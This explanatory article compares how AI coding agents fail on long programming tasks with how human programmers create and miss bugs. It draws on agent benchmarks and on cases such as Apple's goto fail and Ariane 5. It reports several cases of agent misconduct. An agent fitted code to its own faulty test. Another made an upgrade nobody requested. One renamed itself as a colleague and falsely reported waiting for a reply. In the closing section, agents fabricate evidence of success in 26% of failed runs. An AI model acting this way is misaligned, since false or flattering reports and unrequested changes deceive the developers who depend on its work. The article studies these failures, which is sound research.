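# Why AI coding agents fail at long tasks, and how their errors differ from human programmers' bugs

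## What is a coding agent, and what makes a programming task long?

A coding agent is a computer program that writes and changes software on request. It combines a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and generates more text, with ordinary software called a scaffold, which opens files, edits code and runs commands on the model's instructions. The agent repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it determines that the task is done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples.

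Agents now complete many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the question is which long tasks still fail, and why. Any answer will become outdated because the models are improving quickly, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an assessment for the evaluation organisation METR.

### The agent loop on a small request

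Suppose a developer types "Add a phone-number field to the sign-up form." This example is invented, but it follows the mechanics that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent.

The scaffold first assembles a text for the model, containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction for the scaffold to carry out. Here, the first call searches the project for "sign-up". The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. The model's next calls read two files, the page with the form and the function that saves what visitors type, and then edit both. It then runs the project's tests. Forty pass and one fails, because the new field is compulsory and a visitor without a phone number, who could sign up before, now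 gets an error. The model makes the field optional and runs the tests again, and all forty-one pass. It then writes a short message to the developer with no tool call in it, which ends the loop.

Each turn of this loop is a step, and the full sequence of steps is a run. This run took about six steps. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

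The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, so the run ends on the model's judgement that the work is finished, and nothing in the loop checks that judgement. The agent also treated the phone number as optional, though nobody had asked the developer whether it should be. The company may have wanted it to be compulsory, in which case the old test was out of date and the agent changed the wrong thing.

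### Model, scaffold and context window

Codex resends the entire history to the model with every call, so the input grows at each step. The model reads this input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5's context window as 1,000,000 tokens and reports that the quality of a model's reasoning declines as its input grows, often well before the input reaches the limit. When the history gets too long, the scaffold performs compaction, which means it replaces the history with a shorter summary and continues the work from there.

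Writers disagree about which parts of the system to call the "agent". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, another word for the scaffold. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word only for the part that chooses the next action. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (2026), the developer Michael Lynch instead uses it only for the software that connects the model to the files, and likens the model to a brain and the agent to a body.

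The difference between the model and the scaffold matters when somebody has to fix a failure. Lynch describes leaving a long task to run overnight and finding in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what it should name a git branch (a separate line of work within a project). He blames the connecting software. But if the loop worked as Bolin describes, the question came from the model, and the scaffold lacked a rule for carrying on without an answer. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports a related problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. They warn that such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

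So a coding agent's test score reflects both the model and its scaffold. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran nine models, each in one of four scaffolds, and they present their results as those of the model and scaffold combined. Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects long coding runs. Chen and colleagues think the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish more than the model does, though they list measuring how much each contributes among the field's open problems.

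### Tests, regressions and technical debt

The forty-one tests in the example form a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with what the test's author expected. One test failed because the first edit broke sign-up for visitors without a phone. This is a regression, which means that a change broke behaviour that used to work. Catching regressions is a main purpose of a test suite.

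A test suite catches only what somebody thought to check, and if the agent can see the tests, it can fit its code to them. People who build benchmarks for coding agents therefore score the work with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. A hidden test for the sign-up form might enter a phone number with a plus sign and a country code, which the new field may well reject. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 was building a CSS layout engine, the part of a web browser that works out where things go on a page. The engine passed every public test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Two of the public tests covered float layout, compared with twenty-two of the hidden tests.

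Hidden tests can also be unfair if they check something the request never mentioned. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that asks for fixes to real software problems. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they sampled for tests that might reject a valid solution, and 38.3% for vague problem statements. Zeng and colleagues try to avoid this by drawing each request and its tests from the same existing document, such as a programming language's published specification. A failed hidden test is good evidence of an agent's error only if someone has taken similar care to match the tests to the request.

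Once the tests pass, an agent often submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other developers can review and either accept into the shared code or reject.

Tests and reviewers can both let through technical debt, the extra future work caused by a change that satisfies today's requirement. Suppose the agent also needed to check phone numbers on the account-settings page, and copied the checking code there instead of putting it in one place for both pages to use. Both pages work, but the next developer who changes what counts as a valid number has to find both copies. If they find only one, the site will accept a number on one page and refuse it on the other.

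### What makes a task long

Adding one form field is a short task. It would still be a short task on a site with four hundred separate forms, done four hundred times, even though the change would run to thousands of lines and might keep an agent busy for hours. No form depends on any other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same point with mathematics: a thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could take one each. METR's picture of a properly long task is the debugging of a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. (METR states the length of a task in the working time of a human expert, which is not how long the agent takes.)

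Later requests for the sign-up form might be to let visitors log in with their phone number, to text them a code, and then to let one person register several numbers. If the agent stored the number as a single line of free text in each account, phone login already causes problems, because two accounts may hold the same number and people write the same number in different ways. Allowing several numbers is harder still, because every piece of code that assumed one number per person has to change. The task is long, even if it needs little code, because the choice made on the first afternoon about how to store the number constrains all the later work.

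Recent definitions mostly centre on this dependence. *Spine* (2026), a paper on how agents organise their context, describes long-horizon coding as a sequence of interdependent development steps. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes later activities as depending on earlier outputs and also on changes to shared state. Including shared state is useful for code, because two unrelated features can still conflict if both require edits to the same file.

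Researchers still measure tasks by counts, such as lines of code, because counts are easy to get. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares benchmarks this way and finds that the long-horizon ones require far more code than SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to resolve one specific issue. A task in LoopsBench, the benchmark at the top end, can require 26,800 lines. Large programs have more parts that can depend on one another, but METR would not call such a task long to the extent that it splits cleanly among agents working in parallel.

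Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, such as eight to find and buy wireless headphones under $200 on a website. It seems right that a simple task still counts as short on this measure even if an agent fumbles through fifty actions to finish it. But one of their methods for lengthening a task is to string independent tasks together, which is close to what METR rules out. They defend this by arguing that the combined tasks share an environment. For example, a robot that stacks cubes may knock over the cylinder it placed earlier, so it has to check. If so, the tasks were not quite independent, and the disagreement with METR is smaller than it looks.

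Wang, Wen and colleagues reject any single count as a measure of a task's length. In their example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, mostly because of this error, and only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent.

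Chen and colleagues stress that the number of steps a task requires is separate from the size of the model's context window, which limits how much text fits into one call. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a short session in which an agent only has to fix one type error in one file. It reads the file, patches it and runs the tests, but the test output is so long that the scaffold has to compact the history. Conversely, a model with a small window can handle a long task if the scaffold summarises as it goes, though the summaries may leave out important information.

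Multi-step SWE is a benchmark of 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 stages, in which the agent starts every stage after the first from the code it left at the end of the previous one. Zeng and colleagues call the stages steps, though each is a full request with hours of working time. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it release by release to version 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces whole numbers as a separate type, which changes the results of some arithmetic, so an agent that built its first interpreter around a single number type has to revise that code. Across the benchmark, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the stages but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of its runs. Some of that gap is inevitable because solving a task requires passing every stage. Zeng and colleagues have not yet isolated the effect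 of inherited errors by running a comparison in which the agent starts each stage from correct code.

### What "failure" can mean

When people say an agent failed, they may mean that it wrote the wrong code, followed the wrong plan, or missed an error. The failed runs that Zeng and colleagues examined include all three.

Qwen 3.8 Max, working on a set of mail programs, wrote incorrect code for the command that moves a message from one folder to another. It had written a test with the command's arguments in reverse order, and it then changed the code to match the test. The standard that defines the command was in the workspace.

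In one run, GPT-6 Astra was moving an old application to newer software and upgraded a library called Guice from version 2.0 to 5.1, which nobody had asked it to do. The upgrade changed how the application routed two web requests, and the agent didn't notice. The code for the upgrade may have been flawless, but the decision to upgrade was a mistake. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but passed because it compared the application's behaviour with the original, saw the difference and reversed the upgrade.

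An agent sometimes notices an error and leaves it in. In another of these runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation called for a zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

These senses overlap, and one run can fail in several of them. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore allow a run to carry several labels, since a bad plan may stem from a forgotten constraint. Wang, Wen and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures, terms they borrow from the engineering of dependable systems. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is the wrong state it leads to, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. The compulsory phone field in the invented run was an error, but it was gone two steps later and, judging by the tests, caused no failure.

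A fair comparison of coding agents and human programmers has to count bad plans and designs, forgotten intentions and small bugs on both sides. A common view is that agents plan badly while people miss bugs. Chen and colleagues make a similar claim when they write that agents fail in ways a junior engineer would not, by losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished patch done or drifting from the goal. That hypothesis needs testing, because most junior engineers have lost track of an earlier decision at some point, and senior engineers also commit to designs they later regret. Agents also produce small local bugs, like the swapped arguments in the mail command.

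## How do human programmers create bugs, and why do they miss them?

A programmer can create a bug by typing something other than what they intended, or by correctly carrying out the wrong plan. The psychologist James Reason distinguished these kinds of error in *Human Error* (1990), a book about people in general. A slip is an action that doesn't go as the person intended. A lapse is a forgotten intention. A mistake is a plan that was wrong from the start, however well the person carries it out. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a paper on medical errors, explains that Reason tied slips to attention and lapses to memory, so other people can usually observe a slip but not a lapse.

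In *How Software Developers Mitigate their Errors when Developing Code*, Nagaria and Hall interviewed 27 professional developers about slips and lapses. The slips included typing commands into the wrong window and running database queries without realising whether they were on the test copy or the live one. Another developer described a lapse, which was going off to answer an email and coming back with no memory of what came next. An example of a mistake would be a sign-up form designed with room for only one phone number per person, which stays wrong even if the developer types every line correctly and forgets nothing.

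It is harder to say how common each kind is. In *Reducing Software Developer Human Errors by Improving Situation Awareness* (Nagaria and Hall, 2020), seven professional developers kept diaries of their own errors over ten working days. They recorded 65, or about one per person per day, and slips and lapses seemed to outnumber mistakes. But some errors fit more than one category, so the researchers gave them combined labels such as "slip/lapse". The developers could also record only the errors they noticed. Somebody who types into the wrong window finds out within seconds, while somebody who picks a bad database design may not find out for a year, so diaries probably undercount mistakes.

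In the interviews, developers most often blamed their errors on the complexity of their working environment (too many languages, tools and windows at once), followed by poor concentration. Their remedies relied heavily on willpower, and one developer suggested avoiding one kind of error "just by remembering."

### How one breakdown leads to the next

Reason's categories describe single errors, but a bug often results from a series of them. *A framework and methodology for studying the causes of software errors* (Ko and Myers, 2004) adapts Reason's work to programming to trace that series. It calls each lapse of attention, misapplied habit or false belief a breakdown, and distinguishes three types.

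Skill breakdowns happen during routine actions, when attention is elsewhere. In one example, a fire alarm interrupts a programmer who is writing the first line of a loop, and the programmer later forgets to add the code that moves the loop to the next item. Rule breakdowns happen when a habit that usually works meets a case where it doesn't. In Visual Basic, a plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, so a programmer who doesn't notice that 12 and 5 are stored as text gets 125. Knowledge breakdowns happen during deliberate reasoning, usually because the programmer has considered too few possibilities. Say a program displays an unsorted list because nothing calls the sorting procedure. The programmer decides that the procedure is faulty and edits correct code. Slips and lapses are skill breakdowns, while mistakes are rule or knowledge breakdowns.

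To see how breakdowns combine, Ko and Myers filmed seven students programming in Alice, a system for making interactive 3D animations, and asked them to think aloud. Three were working on course projects. The other four, who were new to Alice, each had to build a small Pac-Man game. Using about 15 hours of video, the researchers traced every failure a programmer noticed back to the faulty code, and then to the programmer's remarks and actions at the time.

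One of the Pac-Man programmers wanted something to happen once Pac-Man had eaten all the dots, but she got the logic of the condition wrong. She also assumed that the condition already mentioned the big dot, in a part of the line that was off the edge of the screen, and it didn't. Because of these two errors, Pac-Man started bouncing after eating a single dot. She thought of only one explanation, which was wrong, and changed the condition to fit it. Pac-Man now bounced from the start, but she had meanwhile pointed the game's camera straight down, where the bouncing was invisible, so she concluded that she had fixed the bug. Twenty minutes later she moved the camera again, saw the bouncing, and blamed her most recent code, although the original condition was still wrong.

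Ko and Myers counted 159 breakdowns, which led to 102 errors in the code, and 33 of those errors led to further errors. The three types of breakdown were about equally common. Only 18% of the breakdowns happened while the students were trying to understand a program's misbehaviour, but according to Ko and Myers, these wrong diagnoses led to nearly all the breakdowns that came when the students modified their code. Copied code caused a similar problem. A student would paste a block and update its references to fit the new place, but miss one that was off-screen, and then trust the block because it had worked before. When the program failed, the student looked for the cause in newer code.

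These were seven students, most of them new to the tool, and one analyst did most of the tracing. A second analyst reworked a tenth of the failures and agreed on the broad type of breakdown about 93% of the time. The method also leaves out every bug that the programmer never noticed. A tool built by Ko and Myers provides some independent support for the account of debugging. It let programmers pick a question such as "Why did Pac-Man move up?" from a menu and then showed them the events responsible, so they didn't have to guess. It cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight, which suggests that wrong guesses are more than a minor problem.

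### Why programmers miss bugs

The students at least saw their programs misbehave. To find out how many bugs people miss, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 known faults in total. The original programmers had made at least 19 of the faults, and the experimenters added some of the others. The testers, none of whom had written the programs, were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals with an average of ten years' experience, from NASA and one of its contractors.

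Each person tested three programs, using a different technique on each:

- In code reading, they worked out what the program does from its text, without running it, and compared that with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, including values at the edges of the permitted range, ran the program and checked the output.
- In structural testing, they looked at the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once, and only afterwards compared the output with the specification.

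The programs had about nine faults each, and the professionals found 49.8% of them. They did best at code reading, finding an average of 5.1 faults per program, compared with 4.5 for functional testing and 3.3 for structural testing. This was even though they were most used to functional testing and the code had no comments. Code reading had no such advantage among the students.

People who ran the programs missed some faults because their inputs didn't reveal them, and others because they overlooked errors in the output. Their inputs made only 68.0% of the faults visible in the output, and they noticed 70.3% of those. One fault was a misspelled error message, "word to long", and 73% of the people who ran that program had the misspelling in their output and didn't report it. Some of them may have thought it too trivial to mention, but that wouldn't explain missing the wrong labels on a graph's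 axes or an index in reverse alphabetical order.

Running every line of the code didn't help much either. The professionals' tests executed 97% of the statements on average, and the share of a program that people executed didn't correlate with the number of faults they found. Part of the reason is that ten of the 34 faults were omissions, such as a missing check for duplicate keys, so there was no faulty line for a test to execute. When people used structural testing, 44% found no omissions in the program they tested.

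The professionals also overestimated how many faults they had found. On average they believed they had found 75.1%, one and a half times the true figure. Those who read the code judged their own results fairly accurately (the correlation between their estimates and their results was 0.79), but functional testers' estimates showed no correlation with their results. A functional tester who sees twenty correct outputs has learned only that the program works on those twenty inputs, but can easily feel that the program as a whole works.

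A common explanation for such overconfidence is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret new evidence in its favour. A developer who has just written the phone-number field might test it with three ordinary local numbers, see them accepted, and never try a foreign number, an empty field or a word. Ko and Myers cite earlier research on spreadsheets which found that a single test case often convinced people that their formulas were right. They also cite work that traced many errors in modified programs to programmers having too much confidence in their understanding of the code.

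Neither study can show how much of the missed half comes from confirmation bias. Basili and Selby's testers still missed about half the faults, even though they had no stake in the programs and the functional testers had instructions to try edge cases, a standard way to counter the bias. Testers can also overestimate the share of faults they have found without any bias towards good news, because they don't know about the faults they missed. Ko and Myers saw students cling to first guesses, but they had no comparison group.

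### "goto fail"

In February 2014 Apple fixed a bug in the software its phones and computers used for secure connections. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server proves its identity by sending a signed message. Apple's code didn't check the signature, according to the official vulnerability record reproduced in *Apple’s SSL/TLS Bug* (2014). The flaw affected two generations of the iPhone's operating system. An attacker in the right place on the network could pose as the bank and read everything, as the security researcher Steven Bellovin explained in *Goto Fail* (2014).

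The cause was one repeated line:

```
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

The function runs a series of steps, and each returns a code, where zero means success. If a step fails, "goto fail" jumps to the end of the function, which reports the error. In C, an "if" without braces controls only the one statement after it. So the first "goto fail" runs only when there is an error, but the second runs even when the step succeeds and the code is still zero. The function then skips the signature check and returns zero, so the rest of the software treats the signature as valid.

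A reader can miss this because the indentation makes both lines look as if they belong to the "if". Ordinary testing would miss it too, because every connection to a genuine website worked and the bug made a difference only when the signature was bad. To find it by running the program, somebody had to try a connection that should fail and see it succeed. Structural testing was the weakest technique in Basili and Selby's experiment, but an average over 34 faults is a poor guide to which technique will catch a particular one. Structural testing would have done well here. No input could reach the lines after the second "goto fail", so a tool that lists unexecuted statements would have included the signature check.

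The extra line looks like a slip. One type of slip that Reason described is repetition, such as putting the kettle on twice. But a saboteur might also want a single extra line that disables a security check, and people immediately asked whether it was deliberate. *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014), on Bruce Schneier's security blog, suggests in an update that Apple could trace the line to the login that added it, and reports Bellovin's conclusion that it would have been a fairly clumsy attack. One commenter disagreed that the line was easy to overlook, and thought its survival meant either intent or poor review and checking tools at Apple. An accident seems more likely, though the code alone can't prove it. Either way, the reviewers and tests failed to catch it.

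### When the plan is wrong

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because of code that worked as its programmers intended. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the official account, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, units that measure how the rocket is moving. Some of their software came from the older Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before launch. Ariane 4 required this function to keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 5 had no such requirement, but its software still ran the function after lift-off.

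One of the values it calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767, and it had no protection against a value that didn't fit. Ariane 5 moves sideways considerably faster early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, so the value grew too large and the conversion caused an error. The software then shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup unit was identical and ran the same program, so it failed at almost the same moment. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, reports that the flight was normal until both units failed at 36 seconds.

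Ko and Myers would call this a rule breakdown, in which someone applies something that works in one setting to another where it doesn't. Proofreading wouldn't have caught the problem because the code contained no typo. A reader would have needed to know the trajectory of a rocket that didn't exist when the code was written. People did have chances to notice, but according to a later BTW Media analysis, the specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full-system tests used simulated outputs in place of the real units. The tests therefore skipped the component that was going to fail. The backup didn't help because it contained the same wrong assumption, and a second copy only protects against a part that breaks.

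Programmers also choose designs that they know they will have to revise. *Managing Technical Debt* quotes the programmer Ward Cunningham, who said in 1992 that "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." In a video that Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says he came up with the comparison to explain why his team kept reorganising the code of a financial program that already worked. He argued in 1992 that a little debt speeds up development, provided that the team soon rewrites the code using what it has learned. If it doesn't, everyone who works with the not-quite-right code loses time, which is the interest on the debt, and this can eventually bring a whole organisation to a standstill. So the decision to take on the debt may be sensible, and the planning failure may come later, when the team doesn't rewrite the code.

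Two years later the computer scientist David Parnas argued in his essay *Software Aging* that programs deteriorate even when nobody made an error at the start. Some age because their owners don't update them as needs change. Others age because people who never understood the original design make changes that don't fit it, until nobody understands the program. Ariane's alignment function is a good example of the first kind, because it stayed the same while the rocket around it changed.

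Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found no evidence that, as a general rule, problems take more effort to fix the longer they stay in a program. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, which they think was the largest such study up to then. Problems that developers resolved in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than ones they resolved soon after introducing them. Many software engineers believe that delay makes problems harder to fix, and companies have spent a lot of money on finding problems early because of this belief.

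That contradicts Cunningham and Parnas less than it seems to. A misspelled error message takes a minute to correct whether it is two days or two years old, but a decision to store one phone number per customer gets harder to change with every piece of code that relies on it. If most issues in a project are like the misspelling, the average effort to fix an issue will hardly rise over time, even though a few early decisions become very hard to change. This is only one possible explanation, and Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the effect isn't constant across projects. Still, a claim that an error will get harder to fix over time needs an argument about that particular error, whether a person or, presumably, an agent made it.

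### Losing the thread

A programmer with a sound plan still has to remember it, often for days and across many interruptions. In *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) studied recordings of 10,000 programming sessions by 86 programmers. When returning to their work, the programmers started programming again within a minute in only 10% of the sessions, and began editing without first visiting other places in the code in only 7%. *Programmer Interrupted*, an article about the same data, puts the typical delay before the first edit at 10 to 15 minutes.

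Forgetting accounts for only part of that time. The recordings show where programmers went in the code, but not why. A person may open another file to recover a lost thought or because the next part of the job is there. Still, the habit of looking around first suggests that people don't trust their memory of unfinished work, and one developer whom Nagaria and Hall interviewed gave a possible reason. The developer said that you hold a model of the program in your head while working, and that when something pulls you away you "drop some of that model on the floor", though you mostly find it again later.

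To deal with this, programmers rely heavily on notes, which they keep in several different places, as DeLine and Parnin found when they surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010). Some email themselves reminders, and many leave a "TODO" comment in the code where work remains. But programmers forget about these comments too, according to *Programmer Information Needs After Memory Failure* (2012), It Will Never Work in Theory's review of later work by Parnin and Rugaber. The review also mentions large reorganisations of code as a particular strain, because the programmer has to keep track of many unfinished places at once. One of the diary-keepers in Nagaria and Hall's study was working on three tasks in three programming languages and forgot to update a version number.

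## When does an agent's run go wrong, and why does it not recover?

Most failed runs go wrong early, and the agent then keeps working for some time before anything looks amiss. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report this in *Failure as a Process*, after examining 1,794 runs step by step, 1,184 of which failed. The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works on a computer by typing commands and reading their output. One task is to build a website inside a code repository, and another is to set up a shared folder with the right permissions. Automatic tests check the state of the computer at the end, and the agent gets no credit for intermediate steps.

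Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each attempted the tasks in three scaffolds, making 21 agents. Their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%. To compare the agents on the same tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 of 240 tasks for which they had runs from all 21. They also left out runs that crashed or timed out, so their figures describe agents that finished but were wrong.

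### Three points in a failed run

In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues looked for three steps:

- The decisive error is the error that determined the failure. It needn't be the first error in the run, because agents correct many of their errors.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first visible sign is the first output, such as an error message, that shows something is wrong. Some runs never produce one.

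In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder whose changes git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent made its decisive error by taking that as a sign of success. It was still in the folder where it had started. The command probably printed nothing because it moves to the current folder when its search finds no repository, and that move always succeeds without a message.

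At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and started building the site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step. The agent wrote pages for the next sixteen steps without getting an error message. At step 23, 21 steps after the decisive error, it tried to stage the finished site, and git returned an error because the folder wasn't a repository.

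Lock-in means only that Zhao and colleagues saw no successful recovery after that step, and they say they don't know whether recovery was possible. At step 10, for example, the agent could probably have moved its few finished pages to the right folder with one command. It may also have been warned earlier, at step 6, because git normally prints an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository. The published extract shows no output for that step, so either something suppressed the message or the extract leaves it out.

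Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at about step 12. In the runs that had a visible sign, the first one appeared at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median gap between an agent's decisive error and lock-in, during which it could notice the error and fix it, is only one step. The median decisive error (step 7) and the median lock-in (step 12) are five steps apart, but the difference between two medians is generally not the median difference. For example, suppose five runs contain their decisive errors at steps 2, 4, 7, 11 and 20, and lock in at steps 2, 5, 12, 12 and 35 respectively. The medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 0, 1, 5, 1 and 15 steps, and their median is 1.

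The real gaps also vary widely. In 39.1% of the failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in fell on the same step, so there was no gap. The gap was three steps or more in 43.9% of the failed runs, and more than ten steps in 239 runs, about a fifth. A routine check every ten steps would therefore come too late for most of these runs, but in time for that last fifth.

The median for the first visible sign leaves out runs that never had one, so it covers a different set of runs from the other two medians. In some runs, the sign came before lock-in, while the agent could still have acted on it.

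### How much the labels owe to hindsight

The people who marked these steps knew how each run had ended. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and listed its evidence, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely on the timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

That is high, but both reviewers worked from the same draft, which would bring their answers closer together. Agreement also shows only that two people explain a run the same way. Testing their explanation would require restarting the run just before the decisive error, correcting only that error, and seeing whether the agent then succeeds. The labels come from reading the run, so they can't settle this. A reader who knows how the run ended may also tend to choose an early step. Everything in the website run depends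 on step 2, so it is natural to blame that step, even though the agent had another chance to check at step 6.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well lock-in could be detected without knowing how a run ended. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already past lock-in. They repeated this at different points in 600 runs, half of which failed. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most cases. It caught 18.2% of them when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

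Giving the model the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of these errors that the model caught from 3% to 22%. For example, a reader can't tell that a website is in the wrong folder without knowing where it belongs. The model caught more of the problems with the computer itself (38%), which tend to produce error messages, and the requirements helped little there.

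Many errors that seem obvious in the finished record were therefore not obvious at the time, at least to another model. The early median is still useful for knowing how far back a reader has to go to explain a failure, but it isn't evidence that a supervisor watching at step 7 would have known to step in.

### What causes the decisive error

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error a single cause and sorted the causes into three groups. They call an error epistemic if the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and already had, or could easily have got.

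| Group | Cause | What happens | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent relies on an assumption about the task or the computer that it never checked | 30.7% |
| | Neglected specification | It ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread output | It misunderstands an error message or other output | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It carries on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
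| | Premature action | It acts before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It doesn't know enough about the subject or the tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It picks a reasonable approach but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Something outside the agent prevents success | 8.8% |
| | Other | | 0.6% |

False premises are the largest single cause. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder in a particular location. It began its command with "sudo", a program that lets ordinary users act with an administrator's powers, and got a "not found" error. The error meant only that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder.

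The agent was probably already running as the administrator, since the folder it eventually made belonged to the administrator's account. Its next command tried to create the folder without sudo and then create a user group with sudo, and it returned the same error about sudo. The second part would run only if the first succeeded, so the error meant that the folder now existed and that the agent had permission to create it. The agent read the error as another refusal, created the folder in its own home directory instead, and carefully set the permissions there.

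In Reason's terms this is a mistake, not a slip. Ariane 5's alignment software rested on a false premise in much the same way.

A false premise can be hard to distinguish from a knowledge gap. Someone could argue that the agent lacked knowledge because it didn't understand what "not found" means or how joined commands work. The two reviewers also agreed less closely on causes (a kappa of 0.83) than on timing. The distinction affects which fix is appropriate, since a scaffold that forces a check might help an agent that knows how to check an assumption but doesn't do it, while an agent that doesn't understand the answer needs a better model.

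The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 agents, but their share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in the OpenHands scaffold to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. The same Claude model's share was 57% in OpenHands, so the scaffold seems to affect how agents go wrong as well as how often. Part of this difference may be chance, since each agent had only 89 tasks.

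### Why some runs recover

Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Warning signs were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). Among runs with warning signs, the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successes but only 37% of the failures.

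That contrast probably exaggerates how much the agents differed in attentiveness. Many of the signs in failed runs seem to have appeared only after lock-in, so the agents couldn't have responded to them before it. The tasks also weren't equally hard, and a warning is more useful to an agent that has some idea of what to do next. A better comparison would use the same agent, task and error, and vary only whether the agent checks. GPT-6 Astra's two runs with the Guice upgrade come close to this, since the agent checked only in the run that passed.

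The agent stopped soon after lock-in in only 18% of failed runs. In 24%, it noticed that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps after lock-in, the largest share of any behaviour. Each repair could be sensible given the agent's diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. The Pac-Man programmer whom Ko and Myers filmed had the same problem.

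In another 15% of failed runs, the agent kept trying essentially the same approach, for a median of 17 steps. In 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer affect the result. In most of the remaining 15%, it claimed success based on false evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may spend on a recovery, because failed attempts tend to last a long time. The limit would have to be fairly generous, since about half of the successful recoveries took five or more steps and a strict cut-off would end some runs that were going to pass. Making the agent question its diagnosis when it reaches the limit might work better than making it stop.

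### Fabricated success

Some agents fake success when they fail. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent claimed to have results, or to have finished the task, and supported the claim with fake evidence. This figure is higher than the 15% above because agents often fabricated evidence in runs they spent mostly on something else.

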